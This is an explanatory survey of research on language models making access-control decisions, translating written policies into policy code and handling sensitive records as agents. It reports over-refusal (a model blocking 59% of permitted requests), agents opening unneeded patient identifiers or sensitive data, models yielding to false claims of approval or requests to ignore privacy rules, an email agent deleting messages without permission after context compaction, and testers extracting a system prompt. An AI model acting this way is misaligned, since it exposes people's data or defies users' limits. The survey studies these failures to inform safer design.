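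The same model became even stricter when it checked the prohibitions one at a time, wrongly blocking 59% of permitted requests. Each request had to pass nine separate checks, and each check was another chance to block it by mistake.

Gemma 3 1B scored 53.3%, close to the top score, using a method that has the model argue both sides before it decides. It did so by allowing almost every request, including 94% of the forbidden ones. Slightly more than half the requests were permitted, so a model that never blocked anything would have scored about the same. Some of the results for the more elaborate methods can't be right, because they include more wrongly blocked requests than there were permitted requests.

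### When people's preferences set the standard

In all these tests, someone has already decided what the policy means. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) covers a setting where the user decides. In the study, 307 smartphone users described their attitude to privacy in a short informal text, then made 14,682 decisions in total about app permissions, such as whether an app may use their location or contacts.

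Six models, without seeing anyone's statement, matched the majority's choice in 75–86% of the same 111 cases, with GPT-4.1 scoring highest. Individual choices were harder to predict. GPT-4o matched individual decisions 66.5% of the time without the person's statement and 70.4% with it. For Mistral Medium 3, the figures were 67.4% and 69.9%.

The statements made the models stricter overall. With them, GPT-4o allowed something the user had denied in 10.4% of all decisions, down from 16.4%, and denied something the user had allowed in 19.2%, up from 17.2%. The statements made the predictions worse for some people. A general remark about privacy can be hard to apply to a particular app, and people don't always act on what they write.

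The model isn't necessarily wrong in these disagreements. Groschupp and colleagues showed users some of GPT-4o's decisions with its reasons, and users accepted the model's choice in 49% of the cases where they had originally disagreed with it. They accepted it in 60% of the cases where they had allowed access, but in only 27% of those where they had denied it. The model's reasons may have swayed some users, but others had probably overlooked something. Users allowed access 45% of the time for six requests that the researchers considered clearly unnecessary. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three.

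A score of 70% here therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the decisions were wrong, as it would with a written policy. People aren't a perfect standard for written rules either. Hemken and colleagues asked 23 students to judge 20 of the business emails. The students were right 79% of the time with the matching rule and 56% without it. GPT-4o-mini scored 90% on the same emails with the rule, although Hemken and colleagues write in their abstract that prompting did not beat people. The comparison favours the model, because GPT-4o-mini had also generated the emails and their "correct" answers. Some of the students' answers may have been sensible readings of the rule that were marked wrong because the answer key was wrong.

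### What checking and training add

The database test allows the best comparison of ways to reduce errors. Klisura and colleagues first had each model decide and write the query in one step. They then split the task, so that one model wrote the query and GPT-4o-mini checked it against the user's permissions. They also trained the two smallest models on decisions about Spider databases. These are the F1 scores for refusals, without worked examples in the prompt:

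| Model | Spider: one step | Spider: with check | Spider: trained | BIRD: one step | BIRD: with check | BIRD: trained on Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | – | 0.70 | 0.85 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.83 | 0.88 | – | 0.76 | 0.85 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The check helped every model in the table, probably because a finished query lists the exact tables and columns it needs. The checker can compare that list with the permissions without having to work out what the question requires.

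But the gain depended heavily on which model did the checking. When Llama 3.1 checked its own queries on Spider, it scored 0.66, lower than without a check. Much of the improvement in the two smallest models probably came from the stronger model that checked their work. The check also lowered GPT-4o-mini's score when the prompt included worked examples, from 0.83 to 0.78 on Spider and from 0.78 to 0.72 on BIRD. The result of the check is also still a prediction, unlike a policy engine's decision.

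Letting a model reason before it decides had an effect of similar size. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the two best prompting methods on Spider scored 0.08 to 0.09 lower.

Training gave the best score on Spider, but the trained models did far worse on BIRD, whose databases they had not seen. Training barely improved Llama 3.1 on BIRD. The models seem to have learnt the kind of policy they trained on more than a general ability to apply permissions.

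The highest score in any of these studies needs the same caution. Hemken and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 1,564 invented emails. The trained model decided 98% of the test emails correctly when the prompt included the matching rule, but it also scored 96% without any rule, so it must have used other clues to the answer. In one published email, for example, the sender admits that the information is restricted and then asks for it anyway. An organisation could not expect 98% with its own rules and employees' requests.

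The type of training also affects how often a model leaks. Srivastav and colleagues first trained the Qwen model to imitate example answers, each of which was either a complete answer or a refusal, and its leak rate on company records rose from 46.5% to 55.7%. The rate fell to 6.3% only when they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and gets a lower reward for those that leak. All the company questions came from 100 records, so the test probably reused records from the training. The model would also need retraining if the policy changed, while an organisation can edit rules in a prompt at any time.

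Most of these gains look larger than those from changing the format. In the virtual assistant study, an enumerated list beat informal text by 2.3 percentage points on average, and controlled layout changes often had even smaller effects. In the database test, a check by a second model raised F1 scores by 0.05 to 0.28. However, the two studies used different scales and had very different starting points. The virtual assistants were already right more than 90% of the time on short policies, so they had little room to improve. The database test used smaller models and policies that could run to thousands of words.

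Some of the gains attributed to checking may come from clearer rules. On OrgAccess, a second step raised GPT-4o-mini's average F1 score on the easy set from 0.29 to 0.38, but it also added fixed definitions of full, partial and rejected requests that the one-step prompt lacked. Making rules more explicit in this way also improved results in the experiments on rewritten instructions. To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would have to vary the format and add a check on the same requests, which nobody appears to have done.

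A more capable model can help as much as either method. With the same instructions, GPT-5.1 leaked company data less than half as often as the untrained Qwen model. The newest models in the results above, GPT-5.1 and Mistral Large 3, date from late 2025, and many of the others came out in 2024. No scores on these benchmarks seem to exist for models released in the second half of 2026. Those models are probably better at applying access rules, but an organisation that wants to use one would have to measure the model's error rates itself. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) again argues that a model with high scores on databases with unrestricted access may still break the rules often once access is limited.

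## When the model translates the rules and software enforces them

In those benchmarks, a model had to apply the rules to every request. An organisation can instead have the model translate its written policy into code once. After people and automated tests check the code, a policy engine uses it to decide, for each request, whether the user may see the data. The model may still read the user's message and write the reply.

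With this design, the wording of the policy affects decisions only through the translation. If the translation is wrong, the engine makes the same mistake every time. For example, if the translation drops the hospital's condition about assignment, every nurse can see every patient's medication list. But the hospital can look for the mistake before anyone uses the code, and has to correct it only once.

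### One rule from sentence to test

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool that translates access rules into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. The hospital's rule about nurses illustrates the steps: "Nurses may read the medication list of patients assigned to them."

The model first checks that the sentence states an access rule, works out what "them" refers to, and would split the sentence if it contained several rules. It then fills in a template:

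| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | permit |
| Subject | nurse |
| Action | read |
| Resource | medication list |
| Condition | the nurse is assigned to the patient |
| Purpose | none stated |

Software compares the entries with the hospital's own list of roles, actions and resources. If the subject, action or resource is missing, the process stops and an administrator has to supply it. Otherwise the model turns the template into code, which might look like this:

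```
package hospital

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.subject.role == "nurse"
    input.action == "read"
    input.resource.type == "medication_list"
    input.subject.id in input.resource.assigned_staff
}
```

The "default" line is the default-deny clause. The engine grants access only if all four lines in braces hold, and the last one checks that the nurse is among the staff assigned to the patient. Other software checks the code's style and compiles it. Finally, the tool generates at least one request that the code should grant, such as an assigned nurse asking for the list, and one that it should refuse, such as an unassigned nurse asking for it.

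The tests come from the same template as the code, so they can miss errors in it. If the model leaves the condition field empty, the code lacks its last line and the tests don't check assignment either. They check only that a nurse can get the list and a billing clerk can't, and both tests pass. Only a test based on the original sentence would show that unassigned nurses can get the list too. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that the errors may be correlated and plan to separate the two steps.

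They ran the tool on 485 statements about access. It accepted 389 of them as clear enough to translate and produced working code for 371. That code passed the tests for requests it should grant in 82.2% of cases and the tests for requests it should refuse in 98.9%. Code that refuses everybody would score 100% on the refusal tests, so the second figure is less impressive than it looks. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy blame most of the other failures on badly generated tests. They are probably right that the tests matter a lot, because the pass rate for requests the code should grant fell to 62.1% when fixed rules generated the tests instead of a model.

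### Request lists, descriptions and fixed syntax

The format of the original policy can still affect the translation. In their 2025 study of cloud storage, Vatsa and colleagues gave GPT-4 three kinds of input and asked for an access policy in Amazon's policy language:

- **Concrete requests:** a list of 35 to 180 individual requests, each with a person, an action and a file, that the policy should allow or deny.
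- **Plain descriptions:** ordinary sentences, for example that Alice should be able to read objects in the public bucket (a storage folder).
- **Fixed syntax:** short commands such as "ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/".

GPT-4 wrote 100 policies from lists of 30 to 150 requests to allow and 5 to 20 to deny. On average, the policies gave the correct decision for 83.8% of the listed requests. That may be no better than allowing every request, which would score 88% on a list with 90 to allow and 12 to deny, around the middle of both ranges.

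For the other two formats, a software engineer described 47 existing policies, most of which came from a user forum. Vatsa and colleagues then used a solver to compare each generated policy with the original over all possible requests. Most policies based on plain descriptions were "incomparable" with the original, meaning each permitted something the other refused. So although the researchers found these policies too broad, most must also have refused some legitimate requests. With the fixed syntax, GPT-4 wrote a more precise policy in most cases.

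The fixed syntax probably helped partly because it added information. In the example, the command gives the bucket's exact name, while the description only mentions "the public bucket". A description with the exact name might have worked just as well. The results for the request lists aren't comparable, because the lists described different, randomly generated policies and were scored differently.

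In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) separated the kinds of added information more carefully, on a related task. Graus asked GPT-5.1 to turn Dutch environmental law into decision models, which determine, for example, whether someone who plans to build a wind turbine must notify the authorities. Graus gave GPT-5.1 the legal text alone, the text with labels for who does what to whom, the text with the names of the inputs and outputs that the decision model should use, or the text with both additions.

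Naming the inputs and outputs made the results 37% more similar in structure to the government's own models for one type of decision and 54% more similar for another. The labels helped with only one type, and added nothing once the model had the inputs and outputs. For the hospital, naming the inputs and outputs would mean telling the model that each request contains a role, a record and an assignment, and that the answer must be permit or deny.

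A generated decision model can closely resemble the official one in structure and still make different decisions. One such model, for wind turbines, agreed with the official one on only 30% of possible inputs. Across the models that Graus could test, those generated with named inputs and outputs agreed with the official ones 51–53% of the time. Without the names, the inputs didn't match and Graus couldn't run the comparison, so it isn't clear whether naming them improved the decisions.

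### What a template adds

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy compared a pipeline much like Prose2Policy with a single prompt that asked for Rego code directly. Both used Claude on the same 372 statements. A policy counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style check and passed its tests. The pipeline produced correct policies for 50.3% of the statements and the single prompt for 15.3%. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

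| | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Statements it tried to translate | 77 | 206 |
| Correct policies, out of 372 | 57 | 187 |
| Correct policies among the 77 that both tried | 57 (74.0%) | 70 (90.9%) |

Of the pipeline's 130 additional correct policies, 117 came from statements for which the single prompt had returned no code. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy counted an empty reply as a failure and did not retry, so a second attempt might have closed much of the gap. On the 77 statements for which both methods returned code, the pipeline produced 13 more correct policies.

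Even that advantage may not be due to the template. The pipeline also had a list of valid terms and up to three rounds of correction, which the single prompt lacked. It also adjusted its own tests. If a test request lacked a detail that the generated code required, software added it so that the request met every condition. Code with an unnecessary condition could therefore pass, even though it would refuse legitimate requests in practice.

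The template method in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, by Habib, Zhang and Haider, allows a cleaner comparison. Here the model only fills in the template, and a conventional compiler turns it into a policy. While the model writes, a grammar blocks any token that would break the template's format. Habib and colleagues ran the same model with the same prompt on 714 sentences, with and without this grammar:

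| | Without grammar | With grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Output that compiles | 95.5% | 100% |
| Exact match with a human annotator's rules | 44.1% | 44.5% |

Without the grammar, one output in twenty was unusable. Adding it made those outputs usable but barely changed how often the rules matched the annotator's. That makes sense, because a grammar can ensure that a rule names a role and a record, but not that they are the right ones. For example, it would allow "Billing clerks may read clinical notes", which is well formed but isn't one of the hospital's rules.

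The template itself seems to have helped more. When the same model wrote rules directly, without the template, 89.5% of its outputs were faithful to the sentence, compared with 95.7% with the template and grammar. With a smaller model, the figures were 80.1% and 91.7%. The prompts also used different examples, so the template may not account for the whole difference. But the template has a field for conditions, which the direct format lacks, and an empty field may lead the model to look for one.

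### Translations that let in too many people

Software can find many faults in a translated policy without any information about what the organisation wants. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which turns an AI agent's instructions into enforceable rules, includes an automatic check for invalid syntax, undefined terms and rules that contradict each other. A policy that lets every nurse see every medication list can pass this check even if the organisation wanted to restrict access.

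A translation can produce such a policy by dropping a prohibition. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy tried to translate 77 statements with both of their methods, and eight of these were prohibitions. The single prompt produced a working deny rule for three of the eight, and the pipeline for seven. In the typical failure, the code set the default to "refuse" and contained no deny rule. On its own, that policy still refuses the request, so the omission is easy to miss, but permit rules the organisation adds later can override the default. If the hospital's rule about suspended accounts became only a default, nothing would stop a suspended doctor from reading the notes of an assigned patient.

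Lost conditions have a more direct effect. Five of the 77 statements limited access to a person's own records or something similar, and the single prompt kept this condition in two of them. Nine depended on a status, such as "pending", and the single prompt kept that condition in five. The pipeline kept all 14 conditions because software searched the original sentence for such phrases and sent the code back if the matching condition was missing. This check works only for phrases that someone has listed. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also describe translations in which "the assigned nurse" becomes anyone with the role of nurse, which is the error the hospital needs to avoid.

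In the template method, the excess access came mostly from the engine, NIST's Policy Machine, which can't check conditions. Habib and colleagues' compiler therefore kept the conditions only as comments, so 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) gave more access than the policy allows. The model had recorded these conditions correctly in the template. It dropped a condition in only four of the 714 sentences.

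Habib and colleagues therefore also tested a strict version that leaves conditional permissions out of the engine and lists them for another program to check. If the hospital's template recorded assignment as a condition, the first version would wrongly permit access in three cases: unassigned doctors could read notes and medication lists, and unassigned nurses could read medication lists. Until the other program was in place, the strict version would instead wrongly deny access in three cases, because it would refuse assigned doctors and nurses too.

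Exceptions cause subtler errors. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a finance manager who may issue payments only in business hours. The invoice must also have approval, unless the manager is on the corporate network. A plausible translation has two permit rules:

1. Permit if it is business hours and the invoice has approval.
2. Permit if the manager is on the corporate network.

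A manager on the corporate network at 3 a.m. matches the second rule and can issue the payment. The exception should have waived only the approval requirement, but because it was written as a separate rule, it also waives the time limit. The correct translation is a single rule that requires business hours and either approval or a connection to the corporate network.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well recent models avoid such errors in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon. Each model had one attempt at each of 375 requirements. A solver then checked, for every possible request, whether the policy granted all the access it must and no more than it may. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid code 97.9% of the time, but only 33.6% of its policies passed every check. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 30.7%.

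These scores are strict because a single failed check makes the whole policy count as wrong. On average, the two models' policies passed 71–73% of the checks for a requirement. The checks also come from an automated tool and may sometimes reject a reasonable reading of the requirement. Even so, an organisation that only confirms that the code compiles would accept nearly all of these policies, and about two thirds of them would be wrong by this standard.

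### Agreement in three policy languages

The results also vary by policy language. Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, studied 228 public software projects that use OpenFGA, Cedar or Rego. Few of these projects state their access rules in one place, so a model pieced the rules together from code, comments and documentation and wrote a new policy, without seeing the developers' own. A different model used the same material to write test requests with the decision it expected for each. The ranges in the table cover four pairings of models:

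| | OpenFGA | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 75 | 53 | 100 |
| Decisions that agreed with the tests | 98.2–99.6% | 82.0–86.5% | 76.3–80.2% |
| Sampled tests that people judged correct | 96.9% | 93.1% | 91.5% |
| Tests that depend on six or more conditions | under 3% | 36.6% | 35.8% |
| Developers' own policies that fail validation | 40.6% | 55.7% | 52.7% |

Mostofa and colleagues attribute the differences to the number of conditions behind each decision. OpenFGA works out access from relationships, such as membership of the team that owns a document, and 82% of its tests depended on at most one condition. This explanation fits the gap between OpenFGA and the other two languages, but not the gap between Cedar and Rego, whose tests were about equally complex. Cedar projects come with a schema that defines the valid terms, which may have helped both models use the same terms.

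Each language also had its own set of projects, so the study doesn't show that a given policy would do better in OpenFGA. The hospital's rule for nurses depends on a role, a record and an assignment, whichever policy language it is written in.

A policy can agree with these tests and still be wrong, because both models worked from the same material and could have misread it in the same way. Reparo also rechecks a test only when the policy disagrees with it, which may raise the measured agreement.

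Agreement depended heavily on how much of the policy the material contained. On 12 Cedar projects, agreement was 91.9% with all the material but 57.9% with the documentation alone, mainly because the documentation left out some of the rules.

The last row of the table suggests that policies written by people aren't a reliable standard either. A policy can fail validation even when its rules are correct, and in one project only a configuration file was missing, but an engine still can't enforce a policy that it can't load.

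### Whether a precise specification needs a model

In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) describe a general objection to having a model write policies at all, which they call the "Verifiable Synthesis Paradox". If an organisation's specification is complete and unambiguous, ordinary software can compile it without a language model. If it is ambiguous, there is no correct answer to check the model's version against.

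A programmer could turn the four if-then rules in the hospital's policy into code by hand in a few minutes. But "their patients" in the informal text can be read two ways, and no test can show which reading the hospital meant.

To support the objection, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers had models explain 587 cloud policies in ordinary language and then, in a fresh session, rebuild each policy from the explanation. Most models that reason before answering rebuilt an equivalent policy 86–94% of the time, but one of them, a Claude model, did so only 36% of the time. Models that don't reason first succeeded 15–46% of the time. Translation therefore often failed even when a model was working from its own explanation.

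In the same experiment, the researchers also showed the reasoning models each policy in its formal language and asked them to decide 20 requests, half of which the policy permitted. The models were right only 59–68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of them were much better at rebuilding a policy than at applying it. These were older models, such as Grok 3, and cloud policies can be far more intricate than the hospital's. Still, the result suggests that a formal policy in the prompt is no substitute for a policy engine that evaluates it.

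The first half of the objection doesn't account for specifications that are complete but not formal. An ordinary compiler doesn't accept English, however precise, so somebody has to translate it. A reviewer can then compare the translation with the original sentence.

The second half assumes that the specification stays ambiguous. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tries to resolve the ambiguity before writing the policy. It breaks the requirements into small statements and shows each one in plain English, next to its source sentence, for a reviewer to approve. If the text leaves unclear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the tool asks. A solver then checks the finished policy against the approved statements.

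In their example, a musician lets "band members" download the tracks of an album. If the tool treated "band member" as a role, members of any band could download the tracks. The tool instead linked each album to its band. The musician would only have to recognise the right version, without thinking of the distinction in advance. The hospital could settle the meaning of "their patients" in the same way.

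In 200 cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the correct one 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. The researchers also derived 316 requests from documents on healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's policies could express 270 of these requests and gave the correct decision for 268. The policies the model wrote directly could express 253 and gave the correct decision for 109. But the reviewer in AutoCedar can be another model, in which case nobody at the organisation has confirmed which rules the organisation wants.

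Sometimes an organisation's records contain the information that a request leaves out. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (Wessner, Meuser and colleagues, 2026) examines vague help-desk requests such as "I need access to our GitLab", where an organisation has several servers running GitLab, a software development platform. Records of who works where can show which server the person means.

On 450 invented requests, the best models found the intended permission up to 96.9% of the time in small networks, while some models fell below 20% in larger ones. When software first selected the relevant part of the network, accuracy reached 98.7%. The people responsible for the affected systems then had to approve each change. But an organisation's records don't contain answers to questions it has never considered, such as whether the hospital's physiotherapists should see clinical notes.

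People can also check a policy by looking at what it permits. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers built a tool that calculates this exactly and uses a model only to shorten the description. They asked 41 people to compare two versions of a policy that looked different but gave the same access. When reading the code, 39% correctly said the second version removed no access, compared with 93% when using the tool's summaries. Everyone saw the code first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

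Habib and colleagues use software to turn each translated rule back into an English sentence, then use a second model call to check whether that sentence means the same as the source. Together with a few simple automatic checks, this comparison flagged 75 of the 714 sentences for a person to review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. It was least useful for detecting dropped conditions, missing three of the four sentences in which the model had left one out.

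## Using these findings when an assistant handles sensitive data

In most of the tests so far, someone asked for data and the model granted or refused the request. An assistant in a workplace usually gets a task instead, such as assessing a patient's kidney function, and chooses which records to open. Its access rules therefore have to cover what it opens as well as what it says, and it has to keep applying them throughout long sessions.

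### Records that an assistant opens but never mentions

*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested whether medical assistants open patients' identifying details without needing them. Five models received 100 invented patient records and three software tools. Two tools returned clinical information and laboratory results, and the third returned identifiers such as the patient's name, address and social security number. Five of the nine tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers. The other four, such as looking up a patient's record number, required them.

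Each identifier was a made-up value that software could search for in the final answer. If a model called the identifier tool but its answer contained none of these values, the researchers counted this as silent access, which nobody can detect by reading only the answers.

The system prompt came in four versions. The first, a worst case, told the model to gather everything with every tool. The second had no rule about identifiers, the third had a short instruction to access them only when strictly necessary, and the fourth had an institutional policy that listed the identifier tool as restricted. The user's message also varied. Some users only stated the task. Others claimed to be a senior auditor, declared an emergency, told the model to ignore privacy constraints or falsely said that all tool use was approved.

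The table covers the five tasks that needed no identifiers and leaves out the worst-case prompt:

| Model | Opened identifiers | Opened them silently | Opened them silently under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

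These averages overstate the problem for ordinary use, because six of the seven kinds of message tried to get the model to open more. With a plain request, no model opened identifiers silently under either the short instruction or the full policy. Under the full policy, models opened identifiers silently only when users overrode the rules or claimed approval. When a user falsely claimed approval, Qwen still did so in 38% of trials.

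In one published trial, Qwen mentioned the restriction in its written reasoning but treated the user's instruction as overriding it. Qwen interpreted the rule correctly but was wrong about who could override it, so clearer wording of the rule would probably not have fixed the error. A statement that the policy outranks the user's message might have helped.

The short instruction may also have made one model too cautious. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifiers unnecessarily, but under that instruction it failed to open them in 15.4% of the trials where the task required them. The short instruction and the full policy differ in content as well as length, so the study doesn't compare formats.

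### Why a rule about answers is not enough

Assistants can access more data than a task needs even when nobody pressures them. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents 1,182 routine tasks in areas such as healthcare, finance and education. The researchers decided in advance which data each task required, and every task could be completed with only that data. For example, an agent that needed two laboratory values could request those two fields or the patient's whole record, including the home address.

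The agents opened sensitive data they didn't need in between 6.8% (Llama 3.2 3B) and 52.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) of cases, with GPT-5.1 at 20.6%. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to open more of this data. These models are outdated and their system prompt contained no privacy rule, so the rates don't describe a current assistant that has one.

When Claude Sonnet 4 had opened unnecessary data, its answer revealed the sensitive fact only about 35% of the time, so most of this access did not show in its answers. But the data stayed in the conversation, and when the researchers then asked a question aimed at that fact, the model revealed it in 88% of these cases. Agents sometimes disclosed such facts without having visibly opened the data, so the earlier access may not explain every disclosure.

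Suppose the hospital tells its assistant never to include a patient's address in a reply. The assistant can follow this rule and still open the address for every question. It could still reveal the address later by mistake or in response to a cleverly worded question, and if another company runs the model, that company has received the address too. A rule such as "Request only the fields that the task needs" would limit what the assistant opens.

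Zhang and colleagues tested three added instructions on Llama 3.3 70B, each more explicit than the last:

| Added instruction | Cases with unnecessary data opened |
|---|---|
| None | 29.4% |
| Think about whether the material is private before answering | 22.9% |
| Never expose sensitive data without authorisation | 20.6% |
| The same, plus a list of protected categories and an instruction to refuse to confirm such records | 16.8% |

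More explicit instructions helped, as they did in several experiments on other tasks, but more than half of the excess access remained. One likely reason is that all three instructions concern what the model answers or exposes, rather than what data it opens. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tasks the model completed under each instruction, so some of the improvement may have come from the model refusing tasks.

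The researchers also conclude that confidentiality labels inside the data, such as "do not share", make leaks worse. The evidence for this is weak because only 44 cases had such labels, and those cases may differ from the others in many ways. The researchers acknowledge in their appendix that the comparison can't show what effect the labels had.

### The US standard for health data

US health privacy law has a similar principle. Under the rules known as HIPAA, hospitals and insurers must make "reasonable efforts to limit protected health information to the minimum necessary" for the purpose, in the wording that Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reprints. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the details for use within an organisation. The organisation must identify:

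- the people, or classes of people, in its workforce who need access to do their jobs
- the categories of information that each of them needs
- any conditions appropriate to that access.

These correspond closely to the subject, resource and condition of an access rule. The hospital could record them as prose, a list or if-then rules.

Lee and colleagues write that the standard exempts treatment, which is only partly right. Disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment are exempt, but according to HHS, the US health department, an organisation's own use of records for treatment is not. The department still gives organisations a lot of discretion, so a hospital may adopt role-based rules that let its clinicians see entire medical records for treatment.

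A hospital could therefore follow the standard and still let a doctor's assistant open a whole record to answer a question about blood pressure. Lee and colleagues' test is stricter because it requires each tool call to be necessary. They present it as a rule that an institution may choose to impose on automated agents.

### Rules that disappear from long conversations

Good wording can't help once a rule is no longer in the model's input. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a session approaches the limit, the software often replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may include the task but omit its restrictions.

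In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with an agent that managed an email inbox. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act without permission. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of the sessions.

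The summary kept the restriction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user repeated the restriction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Repeating a lost rule therefore helps, but a summary that has changed the task to deleting emails can still mislead the model.

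The researchers then inserted 15 different restrictions and preferences into long conversations and research sessions. The summaries kept 17% of them on average across the methods tested. Stronger wording helped modestly. In sessions with many tool calls, the best of five methods kept 24% of the plainly worded instructions, 38% when the user called the instruction an important constraint, 36% when the user said it applied for the rest of the session, and 37% with both phrases.

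Keeping restrictions in a separate list worked much better. A small model read each user message and copied any restrictions into a list, which the software attached to the summary. This preserved 90–95% of the restrictions. In a test with two possible actions, the share of choices that respected the restriction rose from about 54%, barely better than guessing, to 93–96%.

These were users' instructions, not access rules in an operator's system prompt. A policy in the system prompt should survive compaction if the software resends the full prompt with every call. Rules given during the conversation are more likely to be lost, such as a policy pasted into a chat (as in the virtual assistant study), a later amendment, or a patient's request to keep a record from a particular doctor. An organisation can store such rules outside the conversation and reinsert them after each compaction.

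### Conditional rules in clinicians' own prompts

Clinicians often write conditional rules. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analysed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users gave to Scout, an assistant that searches patient records at Duke University's health system. They found conditional rules, such as if-then instructions, thresholds and eligibility criteria, in 15,338 tasks (19.1%). For example, one clinician asked for brain imaging and lumbar puncture results if the referral was for a swollen optic nerve.

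The percentage is approximate because a language model did the classification and the researchers did not measure its accuracy. The published examples concern clinical content and the form of the answer, not access, but they still suggest that an assistant with if-then access rules will often have to apply them alongside a user's own conditions. The older models in the *AGENTIF* study followed conditional requirements less reliably than plain ones, so a realistic test should include some requests that contain conditions.

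Scout keeps patients' data apart by running inside the hospital's record system and limiting each task to one patient's record, rather than by relying on a prompt. Security testers tried to extract data across patients and failed, but they used unusual characters to get the assistant to reveal more of its system instructions than Duke intended. They also found that an earlier, standalone version had relied on the record system's permissions instead of enforcing access to each record itself. The developers fixed both problems before the wide launch.

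### Whether the model should decide at all

Windley (2025), in *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)*, argues that authorisation must be finished before a model receives any data. In this design, conventional software evaluates the policy and filters the records, and the application then builds the prompt from the user's request and the remaining data. Windley writes, "If your access control lives in a prompt, it isn't access control." A prompt can guide a model's behaviour but can't guarantee it.

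The error rates in the benchmarks and Qwen's response to false claims of approval support this argument. A model can't reveal a record it never received, and a user's message can't change the decision of a policy engine that doesn't read it. If an organisation follows Windley's advice, the format of its policy can affect decisions only through how the policy is translated into code.

The case for letting models judge is that sensitivity depends on context. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) explains the theory behind this, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. In this theory, privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for its setting, given whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. For example, it is appropriate for a laboratory to send an HIV test result to the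 patient's doctor, but usually not to the patient's employer.

Fixed rules can refer to roles, records and recorded relationships, but it is harder to write them for a purpose that appears only in the user's message. If a doctor may see a whole record, a conventional access check will release all of it, whether the doctor asks about one blood test or the full medical history. The system still needs a way to work out which parts of the record the question requires.

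A model can judge fairly well whether opening an identifier is necessary when it has a clear criterion. Lee and colleagues took 5,188 attempts by DeepSeek V4 Pro to open identifiers and added a review step that approved or blocked each one. When DeepSeek reviewed its own attempts, it approved 12 of the 1,356 unnecessary ones and blocked 48 of the 3,832 necessary ones. When Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same attempts, it approved none of the unnecessary ones and blocked 22 of the necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no errors, but the researchers had used the same classification to define the right answers. They had also given both models the criterion, so models would probably do worse where nobody has defined what is necessary.

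Thornton and colleagues object that contextual integrity measures a flow of information against a norm but doesn't supply the norm. HIPAA, for example, restricts who may see a clinical record but doesn't necessarily specify which nurse in a clinic may see a particular patient's record, so someone responsible for the clinic has to decide.

This is a strong objection to letting a model decide who has a right to data, but a weaker one to letting it choose among data the user is already allowed to see. An organisation could have a policy engine set the maximum access and let the model open only part of it. If the model opens too much, it exposes only data the user had permission to see, which is usually less serious than exposing a stranger's record.

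### Labels from a model, decisions from software

A model could also label each document in advance and leave the access decisions to fixed software. Thornton and colleagues built such software and tested whether models could supply the labels. Each label gives the document's sensitivity level and the roles that may read it. The software checks the label against the requester's role and, for personal documents, also checks whether the requester is assigned to the person the document is about. It denies access by default and ignores the wording of the request.

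With labels written by people, the software decided all 2,520 combinations of requester and document correctly. That shows only that it worked as specified, because the same labels defined the right answers. The researchers then had models label the 105 invented documents:

| Source of the labels | Lists of permitted roles that matched | Wrong permits (of 2,261) | Wrong denials (of 259) |
|---|---|---|---|
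| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 40 (1.8%) | 31 (12%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52% | 64 (2.8%) | 34 (13%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 39 (1.7%) | 28 (11%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 9 (0.4%) | 100 (39%) |
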